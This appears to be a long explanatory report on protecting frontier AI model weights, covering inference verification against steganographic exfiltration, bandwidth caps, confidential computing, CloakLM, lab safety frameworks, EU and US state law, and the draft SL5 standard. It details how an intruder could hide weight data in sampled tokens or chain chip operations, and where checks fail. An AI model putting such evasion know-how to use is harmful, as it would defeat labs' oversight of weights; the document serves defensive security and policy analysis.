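A lab can't reduce outgoing data to zero, because its servers have to answer customers. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) considers an intruder who controls such a server and hides pieces of the weights in its answers. A language model usually has several acceptable next words and picks one at random, according to the probability it gives each. The intruder could instead choose words that encode data, and the answers could still read normally. Filters that look for strange text would miss them.

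The proposed defence makes the random choices checkable. A computer derives them from a starting number called a seed, so the same model with the same prompt and seed should make almost the same choices every time. The check has four steps:

1. The lab logs every prompt, answer and seed in a record that an intruder can't alter unnoticed.
2. A separate, isolated server takes a random sample and runs it through a trusted copy of the model.
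3. It flags tokens that the model was very unlikely to have chosen with that seed.
4. Security staff investigate the discrepancies.

Honest servers still produce slightly different results, because chips round numbers differently depending on how busy they are. In the experiments, this made more than one token acceptable at only about 2% of positions. Where the checker would accept k different tokens, an intruder can send at most log₂ k bits, which is zero for one token and one bit for two. If 2% of positions allowed two tokens and the rest allowed one, the intruder could send an average of at most 0.02 bits per token.

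Rinberg and colleagues tested the method on four open models, with 3 to 30 billion parameters, using 500 prompts from real conversations. On the largest, Qwen3-30B-A3B, an intruder trying to avoid detection could hide data in less than 0.5% of the answers' capacity, making theft more than 200 times slower. On a service that sends a terabyte of answers a day, stealing a 1-terabyte model would take over 200 days instead of about one.

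That example leaves out compression. If a thief could shrink the weights 16-fold, the theft would take 12.5 days instead of 200. The bound also reflects ordinary prompts, and Rinberg and colleagues acknowledge that an intruder might find prompts or settings that leave more choices open.

Checking an answer takes less computing than producing it, typically by a factor of three to ten, because the model can process a finished text in one pass instead of token by token. The lab also needs to check only a small sample of messages. A terabyte a day in 2-kilobyte messages is 500 million messages. If 1% of them carried hidden data, a check of 0.02% of all messages would include about a thousand bad ones. Rinberg and colleagues call the extra cost minimal, which seems reasonable for the computing, but the lab would also have to log customers' conversations, which some customers may not accept.

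False alarms could be more of a problem. The paper gives the rate as below 1% in one place and 0.01% in another. If the rate applies to each token, 1% would mean about five false alarms in a 500-token answer, and 0.01% would mean about one in every twenty answers. Either way, staff would have to look for patterns across many answers, accounts or machines.

The check also happens after the answers have left the data centre, so an intruder who controlled 10,000 servers could send a ten-thousandth of the weights from each and finish before anyone reacted. A cap on outgoing data slows this kind of theft, while the check catches a patient thief who stays under the cap. Both work only if the intruder doesn't control the equipment they depend on, which for the check means the trusted server, the log and the process that picks the sample.

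### Anthropic's bandwidth controls

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it announced "preliminary" limits on the flow of data out of the secure environments that hold its model weights. Its systems can also block traffic when unusual bandwidth use suggests a theft. Anthropic expected the limits to become low enough over time that even an attacker who had otherwise seriously compromised its systems would find it very difficult to steal the weights before the company noticed, which implies that they weren't yet that low.

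Neither the announcement nor the accompanying report gives a rate, so an outsider can't use them to calculate T. Keeping the rate secret makes sense because a thief who knew the alarm threshold could stay just below it. Anthropic could still let an independent auditor see the settings and publish only the resulting number of days.

To set the limits, Anthropic had to find out how data was leaving its internal systems, which also helped it detect and respond to intrusions. Backups, error reports and links to suppliers can all carry data out, and a cap on the answers sent to customers is of little use if a thief can send the weights out through the backup system.

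In the report, Anthropic lists "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses" to its controls among the work still to do. Exceptions matter especially for a bandwidth cap because a lab has to send out the weights when it opens a new data centre or supplies a partner's cloud, and a thief might wait for such a transfer to disguise his own. The lab could limit each exception to one destination and a few hours, and require two people to approve it.

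The controls were part of a security standard aimed at criminals, corporate spies and less sophisticated insiders. The standard did not cover attacks by states that specifically target Anthropic. The company described the limits as a step towards air-gapped networks, which it thought might eventually be necessary to protect weights.

### What confidential computing protects

An egress limit is meant to slow a thief who can already read the weights, while confidential computing is meant to keep the thief from reading them while chips are using them. Ordinary encryption protects weights in storage and in transit, but a chip has to decrypt them before it can calculate with them. With confidential computing, the chip decrypts and uses the weights inside an isolated part of the hardware that other software on the machine can't read.

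The lab first needs proof that it is dealing with such hardware. The chip provides this through attestation, a signed statement of what code it is running. The lab can withhold the key to the weights until it has checked the statement.

According to *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026), confidential computing on Nvidia's AI chips encrypts data travelling between the main processor and the GPU, and between GPUs in the same protected group. The weights sit unencrypted in the GPU's own memory, where access controls stop unauthorised software from reading them. *AI Security Priorities* lists memory encryption among the usual elements of confidential computing, so a lab should ask which memory a product encrypts.

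A lab that rents machines with this protection no longer has to trust the cloud company's administrators or the software that divides a machine among customers, but it still has to trust the chip, the chip maker's firmware and signing keys, and its own code inside the protected area. If that code has a flaw that lets an attacker read the weights, the hardware will not prevent the theft, because it protects the attacker's session like any other.

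Vendors generally don't promise that their products will stop someone who opens the server and probes the chips. One reason is that a GPU reads the weights from memory repeatedly while generating an answer, and Jain and colleagues say that encrypting this memory would slow it far too much. The other reason is probably low demand, since most customers worry about a curious administrator or another tenant, and rely on locked doors and guards to keep out anyone with a probe. A lab that expects to be a state's target has less reason to rely on these measures, since an intelligence service could recruit a technician.

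Confidential computing slows responses by about 10% to 20%, and every machine in a cluster has to support it, because a single unprotected one compromises the protection. The largest group of machines it can protect together is one rack of Nvidia's Vera Rubin system, so a lab needs other encryption for traffic between racks. Even so, *AI Security Priorities* ranks the technique fourth among the most important priorities in AI security. Microsoft is working with OpenAI, and Amazon with Anthropic, to bring it into everyday use.

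### CloakLM: scrambling the weights in memory

CloakLM is a software defence against people who copy raw data from a GPU's memory or from the link between the GPU and the rest of the computer. Serving software normally stores weights in long, orderly blocks, which makes a raw copy fairly easy to piece together. CloakLM loads the layers in random order, scatters their pieces across memory and fills idle capacity on the link with meaningless traffic. The authorised software keeps a map of where everything is.

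Without CloakLM, Jain and colleagues rebuilt models of up to 11 gigabytes from a memory dump in about eight hours. With CloakLM, they could not rebuild even 64 megabytes in the same time. They also emulated a device that records traffic on the link, rather than building one. The accuracy of a small image classifier that they reconstructed from this traffic fell from about 90% to 50%, no better than chance.

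CloakLM added little overhead. On models with 8 to 30 billion parameters, it caused no measurable delay in answering and added 9 to 36 seconds to loading. The dummy traffic also increased the time needed to copy 48 gigabytes from 45 seconds to more than eight minutes.

These results show weaker protection than encryption would give, because a thief still obtains every piece of the weights. In the memory test, the attacker tried the pieces in different orders until the model gave a known correct answer, and someone who had studied CloakLM might find a better method. Shlegeris's changing weights also looked safer before anyone designed an attack on them. Jain and colleagues don't claim secrecy and aim only to make the weights difficult to reconstruct.

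CloakLM also depends on the computer running the model being trustworthy. It does not protect against an intruder who controls the server, because the intruder can read the map. Confidential computing is better suited to that case, and a lab could use both.

### What a rate limit cannot stop

Limiting network traffic does not stop someone from carrying a disk out in a bag, so Brown and colleagues exclude physical insiders from their calculations. To prevent this kind of theft, the lab has to encrypt its drives, store the keys elsewhere, and control who and what leaves the building.

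The limit also does not protect small secrets. At 1 gigabyte a day, a 100-kilobyte document describing a new training method takes about nine seconds to send out. Passwords, encryption keys and release plans are even smaller. To protect such secrets, a lab depends on compartmentation and on monitoring who opens which files.

Finally, a thief may be able to switch the limiter off. If it runs on the same machine as the weights, anyone who takes full control of that machine also controls the limiter, and OpenAI's search for Linux flaws suggests that taking control now takes few resources on systems without the latest patches. The lab should run the limiter on separate hardware with its own administrators, and require two people to approve any increase in the limit. It can then test this setup by trying to send out a large, harmless file and measuring how much gets through before anyone notices.

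## What developers have promised and what the law requires

Most security measures at frontier labs began as voluntary promises, which the companies write, interpret and revise themselves. The European Union and California have since added legal duties, and New York's take effect on 1 January 2027. None of these laws requires labs to reach a specific RAND security level.

### Why Anthropic activated ASL-3 in May 2025

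Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, links a model's protection to what it can do. The policy originally set out AI Safety Levels (ASLs), each with its own security standard. ASL-2 was meant to stop most opportunistic attackers, and ASL-3 was meant to leave the company "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". A model needed ASL-3 once it could significantly help people with basic scientific training to make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

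Anthropic activated ASL-3 for Claude Opus 4 as a precaution, without having established that the model crossed this threshold. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (Anthropic, 2025) reports that the model did clearly better than its predecessor on some weapons-related tests, and that some outside testers found it qualitatively different from any model they had tried. Anthropic could not rule out that the model needed ASL-3, and it also wanted to practise with the new controls before it was certain to need them. It reserved the right to return to ASL-2. *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules* (Crouse, 2025) dates the announcement to 22 May.

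Test results take longer to interpret as models approach a threshold, so a company that waits for proof that a model is dangerous may protect it too late. Anthropic chose caution, but another company with the same results could have decided that ASL-2 was enough, and nobody outside the company could have overruled it.

### Which attackers the standard covers

ASL-3 covers attacks by hacktivists, criminal hackers, terrorist organisations, corporate spies, some employees, and state programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques. It does not cover attacks by about ten non-state groups with the resources of a state, or by states that specifically target Anthropic, whether they use new methods of attack or recruit an employee.

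Under ASL-3, Anthropic promises to guard against "basic" insiders, who cannot get into the systems that process model weights, but not "sophisticated" insiders, who have standing access to those systems or can request it for a limited time. Anthropic therefore makes no promise under ASL-3 about the employees best placed to steal the weights. RAND puts an insider at OC3, so a lab could meet ASL-3 and still fall short of SL3.

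Anthropic introduced this exclusion on 14 May 2025, eight days before it announced that the standard was active. The previous version had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Anthropic (2026) calls the change a minor revision.

The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives two reasons. The weapons threat involves many people using a model without safeguards, and Anthropic thought a universal jailbreak (a way of writing prompts that reliably gets past the safeguards) was more likely to lead to this than theft. Anthropic also argued that so few employees could steal the weights that these employees did not significantly affect the risk.

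This reasoning is only partly convincing. A small number of employees makes a theft less likely, but if one of them published the weights, anyone with suitable hardware could use the model without safeguards, which is the outcome Anthropic was worried about. The company can also repair a jailbreak within days or weeks, but it can't recall a stolen copy. The timing suggests that Anthropic may have adjusted the standard to what it could already meet, though it has not said so. In its favour, it recorded the change publicly and introduced a control that hinders such employees.

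### The main controls and who checks them

That control is two-party authorisation. An employee who needs access to the weights has to log in with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval. The permission expires automatically. The control fails if colleagues approve requests without reading them.

Anthropic says it has added more than 100 new controls, including the bandwidth limits already described. Company devices run only approved software. Changes to code repositories that hold weights or security infrastructure must carry a cryptographic signature, and some need extra reviews. Claude helps with routine reviews so that they take little of engineers' time, but an attacker who learned what Claude overlooks might be able to get a harmful change through review.

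Plans that Anthropic published in October 2024 went further in places. They included fake model weights as bait for intruders, regular sweeps for surveillance devices, and several clearance levels for information such as training techniques, which would protect algorithmic insights. The ASL-3 standard covers only weights, so Cathedral's break-in to sales, personnel and IT systems in 2026 was not a breach of it.

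Anthropic expected ASL-3 to require 5% to 10% of its employees to work on security or closely related tasks. In May 2025 the share was 5.2%, though that figure depends on which tasks count as closely related.

Outside auditors had certified Anthropic's general security practices, and others had suggested important improvements to an early design of the ASL-3 controls. But Anthropic itself judged that the finished controls met the standard, and its report contains no outside assessment of whether they did. If the controls had fallen short, Anthropic's policy at the time, which only the company could enforce, would have barred it from training or deploying a model that required ASL-3.

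### How Anthropic rewrote its policy in 2026

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0. Under the old policy, Anthropic had promised to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever other developers did. The company now argues that if it paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of AI development. It therefore separates what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

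GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause and turned RAND's SL4 into a recommendation for the industry, but did not lower any existing protection. The July 2026 version promises to keep controls at least as strong as ASL-3. Anthropic recommends security roughly in line with SL4 for two kinds of model:

- models that could replace the scarce experts a well-resourced team would otherwise need to develop a new chemical or biological weapon, with consequences comparable to those of COVID-19 or worse
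- models that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or whose contribution to AI research roughly doubles the pace of progress

For the second kind, Anthropic also wants developers to guard against malicious insiders with the highest level of access, including the chief executive. The blogger thezvi welcomed this and the reference to SL4 in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. The recommendation covers the insiders whom Anthropic excluded in May 2025, but the company has not promised to follow it on its own. Its own plan includes logging all critical AI development and using AI to search the logs for signs of insider threats.

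Anthropic's commitment to pause now depends on its competitors. If Anthropic has or will soon have a model of the second kind, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can make a strong case that the risk is contained or until it no longer has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, it will match their protections and delay if necessary. It says it would strongly consider a pause in other situations.

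These conditions may rarely apply, because labs keep their strongest models and the details of their security secret. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

The company has narrowed a security promise before. In October 2024 it removed protection against distillation from its ASL-2 standard, saying its models' abilities were not yet dangerous enough. Sixteen months later it accused three Chinese companies of distilling Claude on a large scale.

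### Risk reports and moving targets

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy introduced Risk Reports, which the company publishes every three to six months. They describe its security measures, among other things. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of carrying out the policy, approve each report. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects some of Anthropic's directors, must also approve it if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the risks that other developers already pose.

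An outside review is required only if a report covers models of the second kind and its public version omits information a safety researcher would need. Since April 2026 the trust has also been able to demand a review, and it must approve the reviewers. About once a year, a third party checks whether Anthropic followed its own procedures. This check doesn't assess whether the protections work, so it can't replace a team that tests them by trying to steal the weights.

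In July 2026 Anthropic stopped promising to share complete Risk Reports with all its regular staff. It now promises to share them with at least 200 employees and gives the rest a lightly edited version. The company said that as it grew, it needed to restrict access to some sensitive information more tightly. The change is sensible for security, but it means fewer employees can notice when a report is wrong.

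Anthropic also publishes the Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of what it describes as public goals rather than firm commitments. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) shows how one of them changed. The company planned to test how its work would run on isolated networks with strict physical security, and by April it had set a 15 May deadline for an inventory of what it would need. On 5 May it moved the deadline to 30 September so that staff could work on a broader security upgrade. It also doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years.

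On 19 October Anthropic reported that it had "broadly achieved" the substance of the goal. It had built prototypes, completed the inventory and begun putting the controls into use, and it planned to run some models in isolated environments soon, but it had not concentrated on the physical security measures. The delay may well have been right, because ordinary weaknesses were more urgent. But Anthropic set the goal, moved the date and assessed the result itself, so its assessment is weak evidence of its security.

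In a second project, which produced clearer results, Anthropic built a prototype that checks whether answers come from a particular set of weights. This check could reveal that an intruder had altered a model. As part of the work, Anthropic began signing all its internal model traffic, which exposed one rare and harmless fault.

### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets two thresholds. A model reaches "High" if it could make existing routes to severe harm much easier, and "Critical" if it could open up entirely new ones. At High, OpenAI promises layered defences, restricted access and regular independent audits, but does not say which grade of attacker these should stop. At Critical, it also requires safeguards during development. OpenAI had not yet defined the Critical safeguards in that version, and promised to halt further development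 of such a model until it had.

Google DeepMind gives the most specific targets. Its Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 recommends SL2 for models that could significantly help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks, SL3 for models that could greatly speed up AI research, and SL4 for models that could automate that research. Outsiders can compare these targets with RAND's list of measures. But Google DeepMind presents them as recommendations for the whole field, and says that whether it adopts them may depend on whether others do.

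Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 makes a weaker commitment. If a model could uniquely enable a catastrophe, Meta promises to stop development, restrict access to a few experts and prevent theft as far as is technically feasible and commercially practicable. The last condition lets Meta decide that better protection would cost too much. Meta had published the weights of its main models for years, which may explain why the framework includes so little about protecting weights.

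| Developer and version | Threshold | Promised security | Who checks | If the developer misses it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Significant help with weapons for people with basic training | ASL-3: most attackers, excluding targeted state operations and insiders with access to weights | Anthropic, with outside audits and tests | No training or deployment of such a model |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Same, plus new weapons and automated research | At least ASL-3; SL4 only as an industry recommendation | Anthropic's leadership; outside review in some cases | Compulsory pause only in two situations that depend on competitors |
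| OpenAI, April 2025 | High or Critical ability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement | Named types of control, no grade of attacker | Internal advisory group, leadership, a board committee and outside auditors | No deployment at High; no further development at Critical |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Critical Capability Levels | SL2 to SL4, depending on the ability | Internal governance bodies | Company reviews its response; tells authorities about serious unmitigated risks |
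| Meta, February 2025 | High or critical risk of a catastrophic outcome | Restricted access and protection against theft, limited at the critical level by feasibility and cost | Meta's leadership | No release at high risk; development stops at critical risk |

OpenAI, too, says it may relax its requirements if a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. Three leading labs have now made part of their protection depend on what others do. Each has an understandable reason, but one careless company could give the others grounds for weakening their own safeguards.

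### The European Union's AI Act and Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. The duty applies to providers anywhere in the world that offer such a model in the EU. The act presumes that a model falls in this category if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine providers for breaches since 2 August 2026. Providers of models that were already on the market when the duty began have until August 2027 to comply.

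The act does not define "adequate". The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, gives providers one way to show they comply. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed it. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the act. A company that doesn't sign must still obey the act and show the Commission that its own approach is adequate.

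Under the code, each company sets a "security goal" that names the attackers it intends to stop. The goal must include non-state outsiders and insiders, with no exemption for employees with access to the weights. Signatories may therefore find it hard to rely on a standard like ASL-3 alone. A March 2025 draft required at least RAND's SL3, but the final text leaves more of the choice to the company.

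The code also lists measures for weights that the company has not published:

- a register of every device and place that stores the weights
- encryption in storage and in transit, and confidential computing where appropriate
- interfaces that make copying difficult, for example by limiting the rate of output
- background checks on people who have, or might obtain, access to the weights
- regular inspections of data centres for unauthorised people and devices
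- independent security reviews and simulated attacks

A company may replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective. The security goal and the listed measures do not apply to a model less capable than one whose weights anyone can download, but the code's other safety duties, such as reporting incidents, still apply.

Signatories give the EU's AI Office their safety framework and a report on each model. They publish summaries when needed to assess or reduce the risks, and may leave out details that would weaken their security. A company must report the theft of a model's weights to the AI Office within five days of learning of it. The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can restrict a model or order it off the market.

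### California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, covers developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. Most of its security duties apply only to developers whose annual revenue, combined with that of affiliated companies, is above $500 million. These larger developers must publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they secure unreleased weights against modification or transfer by insiders and outsiders.

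The developer must also follow this framework, review it every year and publish any important change, and the reasons for it, within 30 days. It may black out details to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety, but must explain in general terms what it removed and keep the full text for five years. Before releasing a new frontier model, it must publish a report that includes a summary of its catastrophic risk assessment.

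SB 53 makes part of a voluntary promise legally binding, but it lets the company choose how much to promise. A developer that publishes a precise target, such as SL3, and misses it is easier to penalize than one that describes its security vaguely. The law may therefore discourage the detailed promises that make a framework useful. Anthropic covers SB 53 compliance in separate documents, so a goal in its Responsible Scaling Policy does not automatically become enforceable. But SB 53 forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and that ban may extend to claims in other documents.

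Developers must tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The definition includes the theft of model weights, but only if it "results in death or bodily injury". This part of the definition would not apply if an intelligence service copied a model and used it quietly for research, and the state would probably not hear of the theft unless the company chose to report it.

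SB 53 also protects employees who assess such risks from retaliation if they report a serious danger to the public. This would protect an engineer who discovers that their employer has ignored a way to steal the model weights, but probably not a colleague in an unrelated job. California's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and amended in 2026, largely follows California's law on which developers are covered and what they must publish, including how they secure unreleased weights. Large developers must also register with a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. They have 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California. But the amended act adopts most of California's definitions, so its reporting rule also appears to exclude quiet thefts. The maximum penalty is $1 million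 for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

| | European Union | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Providers of models with systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 operations | Frontier developers above 10^26 operations; most duties only above $500 million in revenue | Largely as in California |
| Security duty | Adequate protection for the model and its infrastructure | Publish and follow the company's own framework | Publish and follow the company's own framework |
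| Deadline for reporting | Five days for stolen weights, under the code | 15 days, or 24 hours in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |

A company with $50 billion in annual revenue could face a penalty of up to $1.5 billion in the EU, but only $1 million for one violation in California. The California penalty alone would hardly deter a company that has spent far more on training a single model, although a public lawsuit by the attorney general might.

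### Letters from Congress

No federal law gives Congress regular information about attempts to steal weights, so some members have asked the companies directly. On 30 April 2026 two Republican senators, Chuck Grassley and Jim Banks, wrote to nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI. They asked how the companies detect Chinese espionage and manage insider threats, whether they could prevent Chinese actors from stealing their models, and whether they had a policy of telling the government about threats (Office of Senator Banks, 2026).

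Ro Khanna wrote to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI on 30 September to ask what they do to prevent theft and to request data on known attempts. According to Alper, Khanna warned that theft by a hostile group could endanger all of humanity and that theft by China could wipe out America's lead. The second claim is probably exaggerated, because stealing a model does not teach the thief how to build the next one. Khanna also wrote that a country's security and economic prospects had never depended so heavily on the cybersecurity of a few companies.

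None of the five companies is known to have published a reply. Khanna can't compel them to answer, because as a member of the House minority he can't issue subpoenas on his own. His letters are dated the day after President Trump said that technology executives had agreed to adopt voluntary standards.

### Whether security standards should be binding

The main argument for binding standards is that a lab pays the full cost of its security but suffers only part of the harm from a theft. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a security programme costs $300 million and lowers the chance of a theft by ten percentage points, and that a theft would cost the lab $2 billion and everyone else $10 billion. The programme saves the lab $200 million on average, so a lab that considered only its own money would reject it. But the average saving to society, including the lab, is $1.2 billion, four times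 what the programme costs.

Labs have strong reasons of their own to guard their weights, especially against competitors who would take their customers. Those reasons are weaker when the likely thief is a terrorist group or an intelligence service, because neither sells a competing product. Courts could in principle make a lab pay for damage done with its stolen model, but victims would have to prove that the attacker used a stolen copy of that model.

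Customers can't put much pressure on labs to improve security because they have no good way to compare how well each lab protects its weights. A lab that spends heavily on security may release its models later and charge more than a careless competitor. Anthropic thinks its industry recommendations would probably work best if third parties oversaw all relevant developers and judged whether their safety arguments were adequate. It also says countries should coordinate their rules to avoid a race to the bottom. This argument can be sound even if Anthropic benefits when its competitors bear the same costs.

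Opponents reply that threats change faster than laws. RAND's 2024 estimate of how easily a criminal gang could get zero-days was out of date within about two years, and a law based on it would have been too. Anthropic found even its own lists of future controls "overly rigid". This is a good argument against writing particular products or settings into law, but a weaker one against the EU's approach, where a company names the attackers it will stop and may replace one measure with another.

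A binding standard can also encourage companies to satisfy auditors rather than stop thieves, and a checklist would probably have missed the weaknesses that Linwei Ding exploited at Google. A regulator could instead ask for the results of realistic test attacks by a team the lab did not choose. Such tests are expensive, and few people are skilled enough to imitate a state's hackers, but a law that covers only the largest developers would need only a handful of these teams.

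Disclosure is the hardest problem. Publishing alarm thresholds or a list of unfixed weaknesses helps attackers, so Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026) leaves out some details, although all full-time employees receive the complete version. But if a lab publishes nothing, outsiders have to trust its word. A lab could publish which grades of attacker it aims to stop and whether an independent team has tested its defenses, because a capable spy would learn little from either. It could give the details to a regulator in confidence.

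A regulator that kept every lab's weaknesses on file would attract the same intelligence services that target the labs. It could reduce the danger by reading the most sensitive documents at the lab and keeping only its conclusions. It would also need staff who understand the subject, and the labs can usually pay such people much more.

Even with binding standards for companies, a lab that has to withstand attacks by a state will still need warnings from its own government. American or European rules can protect the models that Chinese developers most want to copy, but they can't make Chinese developers protect their own.

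A duty to report every confirmed theft of a frontier model's weights avoids most of these objections. It requires no particular controls, so it would not go out of date quickly, and it would not reveal what was stolen to the thief, who already knows. Keeping the report confidential would also spare the company some of the embarrassment that might otherwise keep it silent. The EU's code already calls for such reports. California could require them by removing the condition that someone be killed or injured first.

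## The SL5 standard: a data centre meant to withstand a state

In 2024 RAND thought nobody could yet reach SL5, the level meant to stop a leading state's top-priority operations. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is the first detailed attempt to specify what a lab would need to reach it. It describes a data centre with no internet connection, in a building that follows the rules for American intelligence facilities. The standard is a draft (version 0.1), and nobody is known to have built such a data centre.

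### Who wrote it and why it begins with buildings

The six authors belong to the SL5 Task Force, which began in March 2025 within the Institute for Security and Technology. About 100 specialists from frontier labs, government and data-centre companies worked on the technical questions. The authors thank OpenAI's security chief, Anthropic's deputy security chief and a former cybersecurity director of the NSA, the American signals intelligence agency, but note that those thanked do not necessarily endorse the text.

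The Task Force wants labs to be ready by 2028 or 2029 to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to, but it doesn't ask them to adopt it now. That timing fits the labs' forecasts, since OpenAI expects to have automated AI researchers by 2028. The standard is mainly for a lab that is close to fully automating its research. Such a lab's best model might be worth more to the lab for research than as a product, and other states would have strong reasons to steal or sabotage the model.

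Sabotage matters even if the other state has equally good models. In *Security*, a talk a year before the standard, Thiergart (2025) argued that a lab whose research was accelerating quickly might never make up the weeks it lost to an attack. The standard therefore covers the integrity and availability of models as well as their secrecy.

The SL5 standard begins with buildings, hardware and staff because a lab can't put them in place quickly. A lab can change a password rule in a day, but a shielded building takes years to plan and construct, and chip makers have to include security features before they finish a design. If a lab waited until it had a dangerous model to start this work, the protections wouldn't be ready in time.

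Thiergart and colleagues wrote the standard as an overlay on NIST SP 800-53, the US government's catalogue of security controls. An overlay keeps the original controls, fills in details that the catalogue leaves to each organisation and adds guidance. This one covers 43 controls in ten families, but ten of those controls mostly refer to a separate NIST document on supply chains. A lab would also need most of the controls in existing high-security standards, such as the US military's rules for cloud systems that hold secret information.

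### The site and the building

The building follows a suitable subset of ICD 705, the American intelligence community's rules for rooms where people handle its most sensitive secrets. The SL5 standard calls such areas Red Zones and requires every device with network access to the protected models to be inside one. Fences and controlled areas around a Red Zone give guards more chances to notice an intruder before he reaches it.

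The walls, floor and ceiling form a continuous, soundproofed shell, with no windows except where safety rules require them. Sensors cover the entrances and the interior. Under ICD 705, guards must respond to an alarm within five minutes if sensitive material is in the open, or within fifteen if it is locked in approved containers.

People enter through a vestibule with two interlocking doors, sensors that detect a second person, and a login that requires more than a badge. This stops someone from following an employee inside. Such an entrance would also have made it harder for a colleague to scan Linwei Ding's badge at Google while Ding was in China.

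Red Zones may not contain cameras, microphones or wireless devices, and at least two authorised people must be present at all times. To hide a recorder like the one behind OpenAI's television, a spy would have to smuggle it in and then deceive or recruit a colleague. The two-person rule is weaker against an intelligence service that has recruited both people.

In government, an agency inspects and accredits such a facility, but the standard lets the lab's own chief security officer or site manager do so. Thiergart and colleagues ask whether this gives meaningful assurance. It probably gives much less than an agency's accreditation, because a lab in a hurry would be judging whether its own building was ready.

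### Signals that leak from equipment

The building must also guard against side-channel attacks, which extract secrets from a machine's radio emissions or power use. The American government calls this problem and the measures against it TEMPEST. In a Red Zone, shielding keeps radio signals inside the perimeter, and dedicated equipment smooths the power supply so that an observer learns little from the power line.

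Machines that process the protected models also need shielded racks. The specification calls for 100 decibels of attenuation between 1 kilohertz and 10 gigahertz, which reduces a signal's power to one ten-billionth. A rack still needs openings for power, cooling and data cables, and a poorly built opening can leak signals.

The draft leaves open whether a weaker specification would be enough. A lab could measure the emissions from its own racks before paying for the full specification.

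### The isolated network and its crossings

The SL5 Network runs inside the Red Zones and has no connection to the internet. It can link several sites, including an office in San Francisco. Thiergart said in her talk that hardly any leading engineers would move to a data centre in the desert, and this design lets them stay in the city.

The weights are in smaller areas called Weight Enclaves, each within a single building. Training and running the model take place there, as does research that needs to look inside it. Most other research uses the wider SL5 Network. Data and code can move only through a few controlled crossings:

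- Outside data enter a physically separate staging area, where software screens them for attacks. People review anything suspicious.
- Code enters an enclave only after testing and a cryptographic signature.
- Results leave an enclave through hardware that caps the rate of outgoing data.
- Traffic between sites passes through two encryption devices from different suppliers.
- Larger transfers from an enclave travel on encrypted disks.

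If the two devices come from different suppliers, a flaw or hidden weakness in one does not expose the traffic. The supplier itself can be the attacker, as the Crypto AG case shows. Network traffic from an enclave must also run through hardened, alarmed conduits once it leaves the Red Zone, even though it is encrypted.

The standard sets no figure for the cap on outgoing data. It relies on the weights being far larger than anything the enclave needs to send out, which automated research could change. If 10,000 AI agents each wrote a million tokens a day, they would produce 40 gigabytes daily. If the cap let all of that out, a thief who used the full allowance could move a 1-terabyte model out of the enclave in 25 days, or in less than two days with 16-fold compression. The thief would still have to get it out of the isolated network.

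One suggested remedy is to remove the agents' intermediate reasoning before their results leave the enclave. If reasoning made up nine-tenths of the text, theft using compression would then take about 16 days. The lab could also let the protected model send out only plans for experiments, and use less capable models outside the enclave to run them.

### Chips that keep data from their host computer

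An AI chip sits in a server whose main processor normally controls it, so an intruder who takes over the server may be able to read the chip's memory. The standard therefore requires chips that protect their data even from an intruder with full control of the server.

Data is encrypted before it reaches the chip. The chip blocks the server from accessing part of the chip's memory, decrypts the data there and does its calculations. It encrypts the results before the server can read that memory again. Data sent between chips is encrypted too, so a device attached to a cable would record nothing useful.

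The standard goes further than confidential computing on today's chips. Memory isolation on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for instance, depends on the server's main processor. The standard also requires protection against physical tampering wherever data are unencrypted, and suggests that a chip might erase its secrets when it detects an attack.

An intruder could export the weights by combining approved operations that are each harmless alone. One operation might copy part of the weights within the chip, and the next might write a block of results to memory that the server can read. Thiergart and colleagues call this a composition attack and describe two possible defences. The chip can check that operations run only in an approved order, which requires the cooperation of the chip's maker. Alternatively, the lab can merge many operations into a single program and verify the whole, which adds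 engineering work but doesn't require the maker's help.

Labs have to raise these requirements while a chip is still being designed. Chips for a data centre that opens in 2028 may already have been designed, and the draft lists the supply of suitable chips as an unanswered question.
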